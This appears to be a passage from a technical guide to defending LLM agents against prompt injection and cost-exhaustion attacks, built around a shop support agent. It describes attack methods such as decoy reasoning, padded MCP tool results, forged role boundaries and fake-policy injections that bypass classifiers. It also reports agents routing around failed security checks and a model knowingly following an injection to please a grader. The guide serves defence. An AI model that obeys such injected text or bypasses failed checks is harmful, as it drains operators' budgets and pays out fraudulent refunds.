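These factors multiply. If the shop normally allows one completion of 800 tokens, a caller who asks for five completions of 8,000 tokens raises the maximum output 50-fold. If the caller also chooses a model that costs ten times as much per token, the maximum output cost rises 500-fold. A server that sets these fields itself prevents this, but injected text can still increase other factors.

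### The cost of resending the history

At every step of an agent's task, the model reads the conversation so far. Suppose the first request contains *c* tokens and each step adds *g* more. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *g*, and step *k* reads *c* + (*k* − 1)*g*. The total is:

```text
input over k steps = c + (c + g) + (c + 2g) + … + (c + (k − 1)g)
                   = kc + g × (1 + 2 + … + (k − 1))
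                   = kc + gk(k − 1)/2
```

With *c* = 2,000 and *g* = 1,500, a run of ten steps uses 87,500 input tokens and a run of a hundred steps uses 7,625,000, about 87 times as many. An attacker who controls a tool's results can increase *g* by returning long results and *k* by giving the model reasons to call the tool again.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request starts the same way. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every repeated token comes from the cache. The hundred-step loop has 150,500 new input tokens and 7,474,500 repeated ones, so its input costs as much as 897,950 uncached tokens, 88% less than without caching. The ten-step loop's input costs as much as 22,700 uncached tokens, so the longer loop's input is still about 40 times as expensive. Output gets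 no discount, and a change near the start of the prompt, such as a new timestamp, makes everything after it cost the full price again.

The shop could also keep less of the history. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, compared keeping old tool results whole, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries written by ordinary code. They ran 12 tasks of each of two types on two providers, and their costs account for caching. When the old results repeated facts the agent already had, keeping them whole raised the average cost of a session by 21.2% to 35.9% compared with the alternatives. When the agent needed the old results, it completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider if they were deleted. With summaries, it completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other.

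### Attacks that lengthen reasoning

Attackers can increase the cost of a single response by making the model reason for longer. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that hides decoy reasoning problems in documents the model retrieves. The model works on the decoys but still answers the user correctly, so a filter that looks for harmful output finds nothing. *CODE* (2026) describes poisoning retrieved documents with contradictions to prolong the model's reasoning. Missing information can have a similar effect. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models that lacked a key premise reasoned in redundant loops instead of declining to answer.

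In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran OverThink on six models to compare it with their own attack. OverThink multiplied average output by 1.5 to 34, depending on the model and benchmark. Their tasks involved no retrieved documents, so they put the decoy in the user's message. The increase might be different when the decoy is in a retrieved document, as OverThink was designed for. The output limit caps the length of any single response, so an attacker who wants to exceed it has to make the agent produce more responses.

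### Attacks that prolong tool calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues did this with a malicious MCP server. In the shop example, the courier's parcel-tracking server would keep the tool's name and final result but change the text around them. The altered text describes a tool that works in several stages and needs a long list of values from the model at each stage. The server withholds the real result until the last stage, and if the model shortens the list, the server requests it again. An automated search tests small changes to the wording and keeps those that produce the most output while still letting the agent finish its task.

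The attack raised the average output per request to between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens across the six models and two benchmarks. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, and the smallest was 66-fold. The 658-fold increase is so high largely because Mistral Large normally needed only 87 tokens for these simple tasks. The absolute token counts are a better guide to how many tokens such an attack could add to a task that is already long.

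Most users would have noticed nothing wrong with the answers, because Llama-3.3-70B still completed its task in 96.2% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 98.1% normally. But the attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the server reserves for active conversations, up from less than 1%, and roughly halved the speed of an ordinary workload on the same hardware. Two safety models that reviewed the whole interaction flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, because none of its content was harmful.

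Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured the cost in dollars. They ran 243 sessions on six model families, mostly with a hostile tool that returned padded results and suggested another call. In the worst session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in the first request. That ratio makes the attack look more expensive than it was, because the sessions began with a user message of only 2 to 10 tokens. Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the most expensive cost $3.40 and the median cost $0.72. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. An attacker would need many sessions to do serious damage at these prices, but could get them through a tool that many customers use.

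Less obvious attacks could also consume more tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, when a tool returned large results from the start, every session ended within two turns, and total input averaged 22.6 times the first request. Total input reached 385.7 times the first request when the tool began with small results and enlarged them later.

The effect may be smaller in deployed agents than in simulators. *Clawdrain* (2026) studied attacks through skills, which are third-party instructions that users install in an agent. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, it found that a malicious skill increased token use by six to seven times in a production-like installation of the agent OpenClaw, and by about nine times in some attacks that failed. They also report that another project, AgentDoS, found 36 resource-exhaustion vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

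A tool can prolong a task even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (2026) describes a status tool that reports two version counters while background updates keep changing them, so an agent that waits for the counters to settle has a reason to keep checking. In each of two test runs, the agent made 42 tool calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them were to the status tool.

### Exhausting a guardrail

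If a guardrail is itself an LLM, an attacker can make it reason for longer too, since it may read the same untrusted text as the agent. This delays the agent, which has to wait for the guardrail's verdict before acting. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary decoy problems barely affect such a guardrail. Six earlier attacks lengthened its reasoning by at most 20%, because a guardrail inspects a puzzle in a web page instead of trying to solve it.

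Their own attack instead injects text that looks like a safety procedure, with risk categories to assess and rules against cutting the analysis short. The guardrail follows this text as though it were part of its own instructions. The researchers used an automated search to find text that maximised the length of one small open-weight guardrail's reasoning, then tested the results on eight models, including that one. The attacks made the models' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as it was on a harmless input of similar size. A classifier trained to detect prompt injection scored the attacks below 0.001, where 1 means certain injection.

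Zhou, Wang and colleagues also tested complete agents. On a simulated shopping site, text hidden from human visitors made guardrail checks take 27.6 times as long on average. In the worst task, a checkout, the guardrail used 168,045 tokens and almost 22 minutes over 15 steps. In a system where several agents exchanged messages, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. On average, that type of attack made checks take eight times as long. When four agents shared a guardrail, the attack on one made the others wait about two minutes.

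The evidence is weaker for desktop agents. The guardrail tested there had learned to give short verdicts, and the researchers increased its token use 18-fold by making it continue past its usual stopping point. This seems to require control over how the operator runs the guardrail, which their threat model rules out. They also argue that a more capable guardrail is more vulnerable because it follows the injected procedure more faithfully. Their shopping test gives only mixed support for this, since the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by only 6.9.

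An attacker can also deny service without slowing the guardrail, by making it reject safe requests such as a legitimate refund. Zhang and two colleagues (2024) studied attacks that cause such false rejections in *Safeguard is a Double-edged Sword*.

### Parameters that stall or crash an inference server

If the shop runs its own model, a single request field can disrupt the inference server before the model writes anything. If the server reserves memory for every completion a caller requests and doesn't limit the number, one request can exhaust the memory. A caller might also supply a pattern or schema for the output, which the server must convert into rules for choosing tokens. A complicated pattern can keep a processor busy for a long time, and an invalid one can crash the server if the code doesn't catch the error. A chat template from a caller can contain a loop that takes too long to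 finish.

These flaws affect everyone who uses the server, because it processes many callers' requests together. Token budgets don't help, since a request that exploits them may use almost no tokens. The gateway should cap every number it forwards, and callers should choose an output format by name from a list the shop has tested. The server can convert any other pattern in a separate process with limits on time and memory, so a failure there doesn't stop the model.

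### Limits and what they miss

A per-request limit is the simplest control, and a server that builds its requests from an allowlist already has one. It caps the cost of each request but not the number of requests. A low output limit can also cut off good answers, and if it includes reasoning tokens, the model can use them all on a decoy and return no answer.

A budget for each user limits repeated requests. The shop should count tokens or money, because a limit of 20 requests a minute counts a short question the same as a hundred-step task. It should also reserve the maximum cost of a request before sending it and return the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, a customer with $1 left could send ten requests at once, and each would pass the check. Per-user budgets don't stop someone who opens many accounts. And if a stranger plants the expensive text, it uses up the budget of the customer whose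 agent reads it.

The shop therefore also needs a budget for each task that covers everything the task triggers, including guardrail checks, other agents and any tools that charge for use. Choosing the amount is difficult. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared a fixed limit of $0.10 with one that rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 when the runtime confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent completed 13 of 24 long tasks under the fixed limit, at an average cost of $0.099, and 22 of 24 under the flexible one, at an average of $0.113. The test covered only one model and a small set of tasks, but the design is sensible because neither the agent nor a tool can unlock more money by claiming progress. In the shop, a successful order lookup could count as a milestone.

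Step limits are easy to enforce, but they count every step equally, however much it consumes. The attack by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues worked with six tool calls, so a limit of ten would not have stopped it. They also found that the attack adapted to token and call limits and used as much of the allowance as it could. A strict limit also stops legitimate work. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls, the limit interrupted all 60 of their ordinary 8-to-12-step workflows.

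Loop detection looks for an agent that repeats itself without progress. A rule that matches identical calls misses an attacker who changes the arguments or sends the agent back and forth between tools. It can also stop an agent that has good reason to keep checking on a delivery. Zhang, Xia and colleagues instead monitored how fast the input grew. In their middle setting, the monitor stopped a session if the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first request. It wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

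This monitor misses slow growth. The loop in the earlier calculation adds only 1,500 tokens per step, so it would never trigger the rule, yet it reads 7.6 million tokens in a hundred steps. A ceiling of 20,000 input tokens per request would stop that loop at the fourteenth step, after it had read 143,000 tokens. This is a good reason to combine limits. Using four types of limit, Zhang, Xia and colleagues stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, under each of three settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven sequences, most designed to stay below the growth limit. The full set of limits stopped those too, and each sequence cost at most $0.105 before it was stopped.

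A timeout limits how long the shop waits but may not limit its bill. If the server stops waiting without cancelling the request, the provider may keep generating text and charging for it. Automatic retries can then add to the bill by repeating the same slow request.

### Whether a guardrail that times out should allow or refuse

When a guardrail times out, the system must also either allow or refuse the action being checked. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both options on their shopping site with a 30-second limit. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the guardrail timed out 17 times over ten tasks. In one task, the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order while 10 of its 11 steps went unreviewed. When the system refused actions after a timeout, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. The agent completed six tasks when timed-out actions were allowed, three when they were refused,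 and five without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates, but the order shows that allowing actions after a timeout can let a payment through unreviewed.

The researchers conclude that the attacker wins either way, which is true if one rule covers every action, but the shop can choose a rule for each tool. If the check on a refund times out, the refund should wait for an employee, because a delay does less harm than a wrong payment. An order lookup can go ahead without the check if ordinary code has already confirmed that the order belongs to the customer. An attacker could still delay refunds by planting text in order records, so the shop should limit how much guardrail time one task can use and keep slow checks from holding up other customers.

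The agent must also be unable to work around a refusal. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose security checks, such as a scan before a file upload, failed partway through a task. An attacker could cause such a failure without writing any instructions, for example by using up a request quota that the scanner shares with another application. The agent continued another way, without the protection, in 41 of 249 runs with a failed check, compared with 9 of 247 runs where a random operation failed. Most of these agents still completed the user's task, so the result looked normal.

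In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected actions after receiving a genuine result showing that a check had failed. When the runtime blocked any action without the required evidence, they observed no unprotected actions in 576 scheduled runs, compared with 97 violations without enforcement. The shop's refund function should therefore require both a qualifying order and a completed guardrail check before it pays.

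## Training models to respect roles, and detecting attacks

A completed guardrail check protects a refund only if its result is correct, and most tool calls depend first on the model's own judgement. To improve both, developers train models to rank instructions by role and run classifiers that check the model's input for attacks.

### Instruction-hierarchy training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained it into a model. Their version ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and OpenAI later added the developer role. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent training method. They define the hierarchy as a set of acceptable responses, *B*, that each role in turn can narrow. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then:

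```text
B_0 = all possible responses
B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i     if at least one response satisfies both
B_i = B_(i−1)           otherwise
```

In the shop example, a request for a reply in Spanish narrows the set of allowed replies. No allowed reply could grant a refund after the thirty-day limit, so the model ignores a request for one.

Read literally, the formula also lets a model follow instructions in a tool result, as long as they don't conflict with anything ranked above them. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter and gives tool messages no authority. A model trained mainly on conflicting instructions might learn the looser rule. Fisher, an independent researcher, found a pattern consistent with this in an informal test of 16 larger models. The models complied in 88.5% of trials when a tool result told them to add a string of characters to their answer, but in 34.4% when it told them, in similarly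 calm wording, to replace the answer with the string. Real attackers usually want the model to do something extra, such as issue an additional refund.

#### How the training works

Each task in Guo and colleagues' dataset has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. For example, the instruction might be to keep a PIN secret, and the program checks whether the response contains it. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects the conflict between the two messages and not the difficulty of the task. The graders are programs because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language-model grader.

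During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the attack that fills the slot. It tries the attack on the current version of the model being trained and uses the grader's verdict to revise it, repeating this until it runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final attack several times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely. Because the attacker always works against the latest version, the attacks get harder as the model improves.

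A model could also earn a high reward by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The model also got better at resisting a form of role spoofing missing from the training data, in which a lower-priority message contains a fake system message. On OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. The model did not improve when system and developer messages conflicted, and its ordinary chat answers beat those of the older model o1 less often (66% of comparisons, down from 71%).

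People who could revise their attacks succeeded more often than the fixed set of attacks did. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. They broke GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of tasks and the trained version in 11.7%. The tasks involved simple rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so 11.7% is not an estimate for an agent that handles refunds. An automated attacker also succeeded more often as it trained against the finished model.

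### Separate channels and preference training

StruQ, short for structured queries, trains a model to treat instructions and data as separate channels. As *ResumeShield* (2026) explains, the method reserves delimiter tokens for the system designer and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the prompt channel. SecAlign instead uses preference training. Its training data pairs each poisoned input with two responses, one that does the original task and one that follows the injection, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Meta SecAlign is a successor released as an open model.

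A reserved delimiter stops an attacker from creating the real token, but the attacker can still claim a role in words. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to search for text that would make a StruQ model print a chosen phrase. The search succeeded in every case they tested, mostly with text that imitated a system prompt. One successful text was worded as a message from the system and described an output format that required the phrase.

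### Marking the source of every token

In an ordinary chat template, the role appears only at the start of a message, and the model has to carry that information forward through everything that follows. Several proposals change the architecture to make this easier:

- Role embeddings add a learned vector for the role to every token.
- Positional gaps skip some position numbers between messages, which shows the model where each one ends.
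- Separate streams feed text from different roles into the model in parallel.

According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers behind these proposals report more resistance to prompt injection but don't test forged special tokens. The omission is surprising because these designs ought to stop that attack best. The customer who types a fake marker still can't change the vector that the shop's software adds to each token.

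Training may also teach a model to rely on cues other than roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, ask whether defences teach models to tell roles apart or only to recognise familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues summarise that paper as showing that fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on a message's position. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that position encodes where a token is, not who wrote it. The paper argues that ordinary designs can't guarantee that instructions and data stay separate, but it exempts an architecture with a source tag that users can't write and every layer preserves. The exemption doesn't guarantee separation, because the model still has to learn to act on the tag. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a model can represent a conflict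 between roles and still resolve it wrongly.

#### Provenance-aware transformers

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tag every token with one of four sources: the operator, the assistant, the user or untrusted outside content. Their model adds a vector for the source to each token and also changes how much attention each token pays to earlier ones. The attention score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* becomes:

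```text
score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d  +  B[source of i, source of j]
```

The first term is the usual content-based score. *B* is a learned four-by-four table, initialized with a large penalty wherever an assistant or user token attends to an untrusted one. A penalty of 5, for example, would reduce the untrusted token's weight to under 1% of its usual value, before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1.

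Three kinds of attack that were not in the training data each succeeded 0.05% of the time or less against all four models tested, which had between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse. On one of the three test sets, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 17.77% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.03% with the new design. Two attacks optimised against the protected Llama model succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time.

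These results may not carry over to an agent, because of how the researchers labelled their training data. They inserted an attack into a harmless passage, then tagged only the attack as untrusted and the rest of the passage as user input. The shop can't do this, because it knows that an order record came from a tool but not which sentence in it an attacker wrote. It would have to tag the whole record as untrusted, and the model would then give little weight to the order details it needs. A fairer test would tag whole tool results and measure whether the model can still use the facts in them.

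### Injection classifiers and activation probes

An injection classifier is usually a small model that reads each input or tool result and estimates whether it contains an attack. The operator can add one without changing the main model. False alarms are common because harmless text can contain words that also occur in attacks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes PIGuard, a classifier trained to reduce these false alarms, and NotInject, which measures them using harmless prompts that contain typical trigger words. It also notes that PIGuard classifies text without regard to the particular agent's purpose. A refund request, for example, is normal in the shop's support queue but suspicious in a courier's tracking data.

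When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 order records a day and ten contain attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless records would raise about 109 alerts, of which nine would be real. If each alert blocks a tool result, most of the affected customers will have done nothing wrong.

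Classifiers also vary widely in how many attacks they miss. Zhang, Huang and Gu compared defences on four fixed sets of attacks and found that Meta's PromptGuard missed 28.0% to 53.8% of attacks, depending on the set, while PromptLocate missed 0.0% to 8.0%.

A provider can instead detect attacks from the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic uses linear probes on the activations of Claude Opus 5 to flag injected instructions. Edelman and colleagues' own probe is meant to detect text that the model has assigned to the wrong role. Other researchers have trained probes to detect when a model's activations drift away from the user's task.

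ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny saying that the attack success rate drops to about zero when Opus 5's training, the probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode work together. His statement doesn't include the number of attempts, so it is hard to compare with other results. Guo and colleagues tested a similar combination on their own tasks. Their monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each response for violations of the hierarchy. When they added it, the paid attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%.

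### What developers report about current models

Published success rates for prompt injection depend on where the agent works, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether safeguards outside the model are on. Two sets of results from Anthropic separate these factors. In November 2025, Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, gave separate figures for coding and for using a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat.

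| Model and setting | Attempts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0.0 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |

The 1.4% browser rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the 200-attempt rates measure how often at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The two can't be compared directly, and the browser rate does not mean that the agent withstood 98.6% of attackers. Rates also differed between coding and the graphical interface, so one product's rate may not apply to another.

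Newer models do much better on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's system card in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts alone does not show whether the attacker learned from each failure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

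The comparison with rivals comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but other evidence supports it. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 study in which automated attacks succeeded 25% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 11% of the time against the older Opus 4.5. An earlier Gray Swan comparison found attack success rates as high as 92% among rival models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

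Anthropic has since released stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusal matters here because it is a second line of defence when a model mistakes an attacker for the user.

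#### Attacks that the headline rates may miss

Edelman and colleagues found that Opus 5 can resist ordinary injections and still accept a forged boundary. Fisher saw the same contrast in a smaller test. Opus 5 never followed a plain instruction in a tool result, but it followed the instruction in 33% of trials with a generic forged boundary and in 83% with one in the style of Meta's Llama 3. Each rate comes from only six trials, and no successes in six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The attack also asked only for a meaningless string.

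In his other test, Fisher gave 16 models a refund tool and a refund policy, then planted text in a support ticket telling the model to refund $500. Twelve of the models did so at least once, and 34 of the 144 trials ended in a fraudulent refund. A calm note that resembled a system message worked in 24 of 48 trials. An order to ignore the refund policy worked in nine of 48, possibly because it made the rule violation obvious.

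Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Fisher's trials, Qwen3.5 identified the injection as an attack in 62 of 86 cases and followed it anyway in 39 of them. Its written reasoning suggested it was trying to guess what the grader wanted. Other models could make the opposite guess and resist an attack only because it looks like a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

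### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidates, scored them against the defended model, and used the best ones to propose more. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

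| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning on separate channels | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
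| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The successful attacks often looked ordinary. One that got past the Protect AI classifier read like an office policy requiring that a tracking file be deleted every time a calendar was changed. A classifier that flagged such text would also flag many genuine policies.

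Data Sentinel shows how misleading results on a fixed test set can be. This detector tells a model to repeat a secret key and flags the input as an attack if the model doesn't. In Zhang, Huang and Gu's 2026 comparison, it missed at most 2.3% of attacks on any of the four sets. Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed it in every case with text that redefined the task, so that the model repeated the key and then did what the attacker wanted.

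The study shows that a determined attacker could defeat these defences, but not how hard that would be. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they gave their search the classifiers' confidence scores, which an attacker on the shop's website would not normally see. They also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend classifiers as one layer, since these are easy to add and block less skilled attackers.

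Later work has partly answered the criticism. Nasr and colleagues argued, from experience with image classifiers, that training works only if it generates new attacks against the model as it learns. IH-Challenge, which Nasr co-wrote, does this, and it reduced the success of adaptive human attackers by about two thirds. Zhang, Huang and Gu also tested their own defence against attacks with full access to the model, including GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. These attacks had low success rates, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable against language models, so the result is weaker evidence for the defence than low success rates against a search over ordinary text or a human competition would be.

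### Why a low rate says little about an attacker who retries

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes that the *n* attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability *p*. We can check the independence assumption against the published figures. All values are percentages.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
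|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | Almost 100 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5 | 15 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions, most clearly after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 47% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5, but even a hundred attempts per scenario would succeed in only 10% of scenarios. The one-attempt rate alone doesn't show whether repeated attempts would eventually succeed in every scenario.

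Assuming independence can also make the prediction too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure, as Nasr and colleagues did in their searches, has a better chance on the next attempt. The paid attackers in OpenAI's study succeeded in about 0.4% of attempts against the trained GPT-5-Mini, but they made 52 attempts per task on average, and 11.7% of the tasks ended in a successful attack.

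If the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were a random sample, the true rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, even though the measured rate was zero. The result sets no limit on the rate for attacks unlike those in the sample.

The operator partly controls how many attempts an attacker gets. If Opus 5's rate of 0.2% applied to the shop and attempts were independent, 1,000 poisoned gift messages would produce at least one success about 86% of the time. The shop could notice that many failures and block the sender. But an attacker can also place orders under their own name, ask the agent about them and revise the gift message until it works. Each of these trials looks like an ordinary support chat, and the first message that reaches another customer's order may be one that has already worked in these trials.

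## Enforcing authority outside the model

An attacker who tests gift messages on their own orders may eventually find one that deceives the model. The shop can still avoid a loss if the software that carries out the model's requests enforces the rules itself. That software can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions and check each proposed action against the shop's records.

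### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model receives trusted instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. This protects the choice of actions, but a malicious gift message could still make the quarantined model return a false value, which the privileged model would then use. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds labels that record where every value came from.

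Suppose a customer asks the agent to refund the kettle and email the person who sent it, whose address is in the gift message. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's process, which would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request, but no order data, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
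3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The program might be:

```python
order   = look_up_order()
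address = quarantined_model("Find the sender's email address", order.gift_message)
issue_refund(order.number, order.amount_paid)
send_email(address, "The kettle arrived broken, so the shop refunded it.")
```

A demand for a second refund in the gift message has no effect, because the program contains only one refund call and its author never saw the message. The message can still supply a false email address. The policy might let a harmless email go to any address but block one containing the customer's home address, because the home address's label does not list the recipient as a permitted reader.

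CaMeL trusts whoever writes the request, which in the shop is the customer, so it would protect the customer from a malicious gift message but not the shop from a dishonest customer. The privileged model also trusts tool descriptions, so a poisoned description from the courier could influence the program.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. Developers of competing systems have measured much lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that the adapted version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system and another called Progent each completed 59. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CaMeL completed about 40% to 44% of tasks. Differences in models and adaptations probably explain some of the gap, and competitors have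 little reason to tune CaMeL as carefully as their own systems.

Those attacks did not adapt to the defences, so *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that do. Another model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against the PIGuard classifier from 0.0% to 28.0%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan but also uses a model to judge instructions, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

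Checks on origin held up better than classifiers because rewording an injection does not change where it came from. These checks still depend on correct policies. Several AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, one of the origin-tracking defences compared.

### Later systems built on CaMeL

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a program investigates a complaint at length and then tries to issue a refund without a required approval, the shop pays for all the earlier steps before the policy stops it. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it. It converts the program into a map of possible states and tests it against rules such as these:

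```text
Always( refund issued  →  approval already given )
Always( ticket opened  →  eventually ticket closed )
```

The second rule is hard to express in CaMeL because no single call can break it. If a program could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model a sequence of steps that would break it and prompts the model to fix the program. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

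Another weakness appears when one agent delegates work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that was asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A malicious instruction in the applicant database reached the first two agents as untrusted data and did not change their programs. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

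Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, though their custom attack did. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

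### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which tracks how data moves through a system and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When a step combines several values, the result gets the strictest combination:

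```text
trusted(result) = every input is trusted
readers(result) = people allowed to read every input
```

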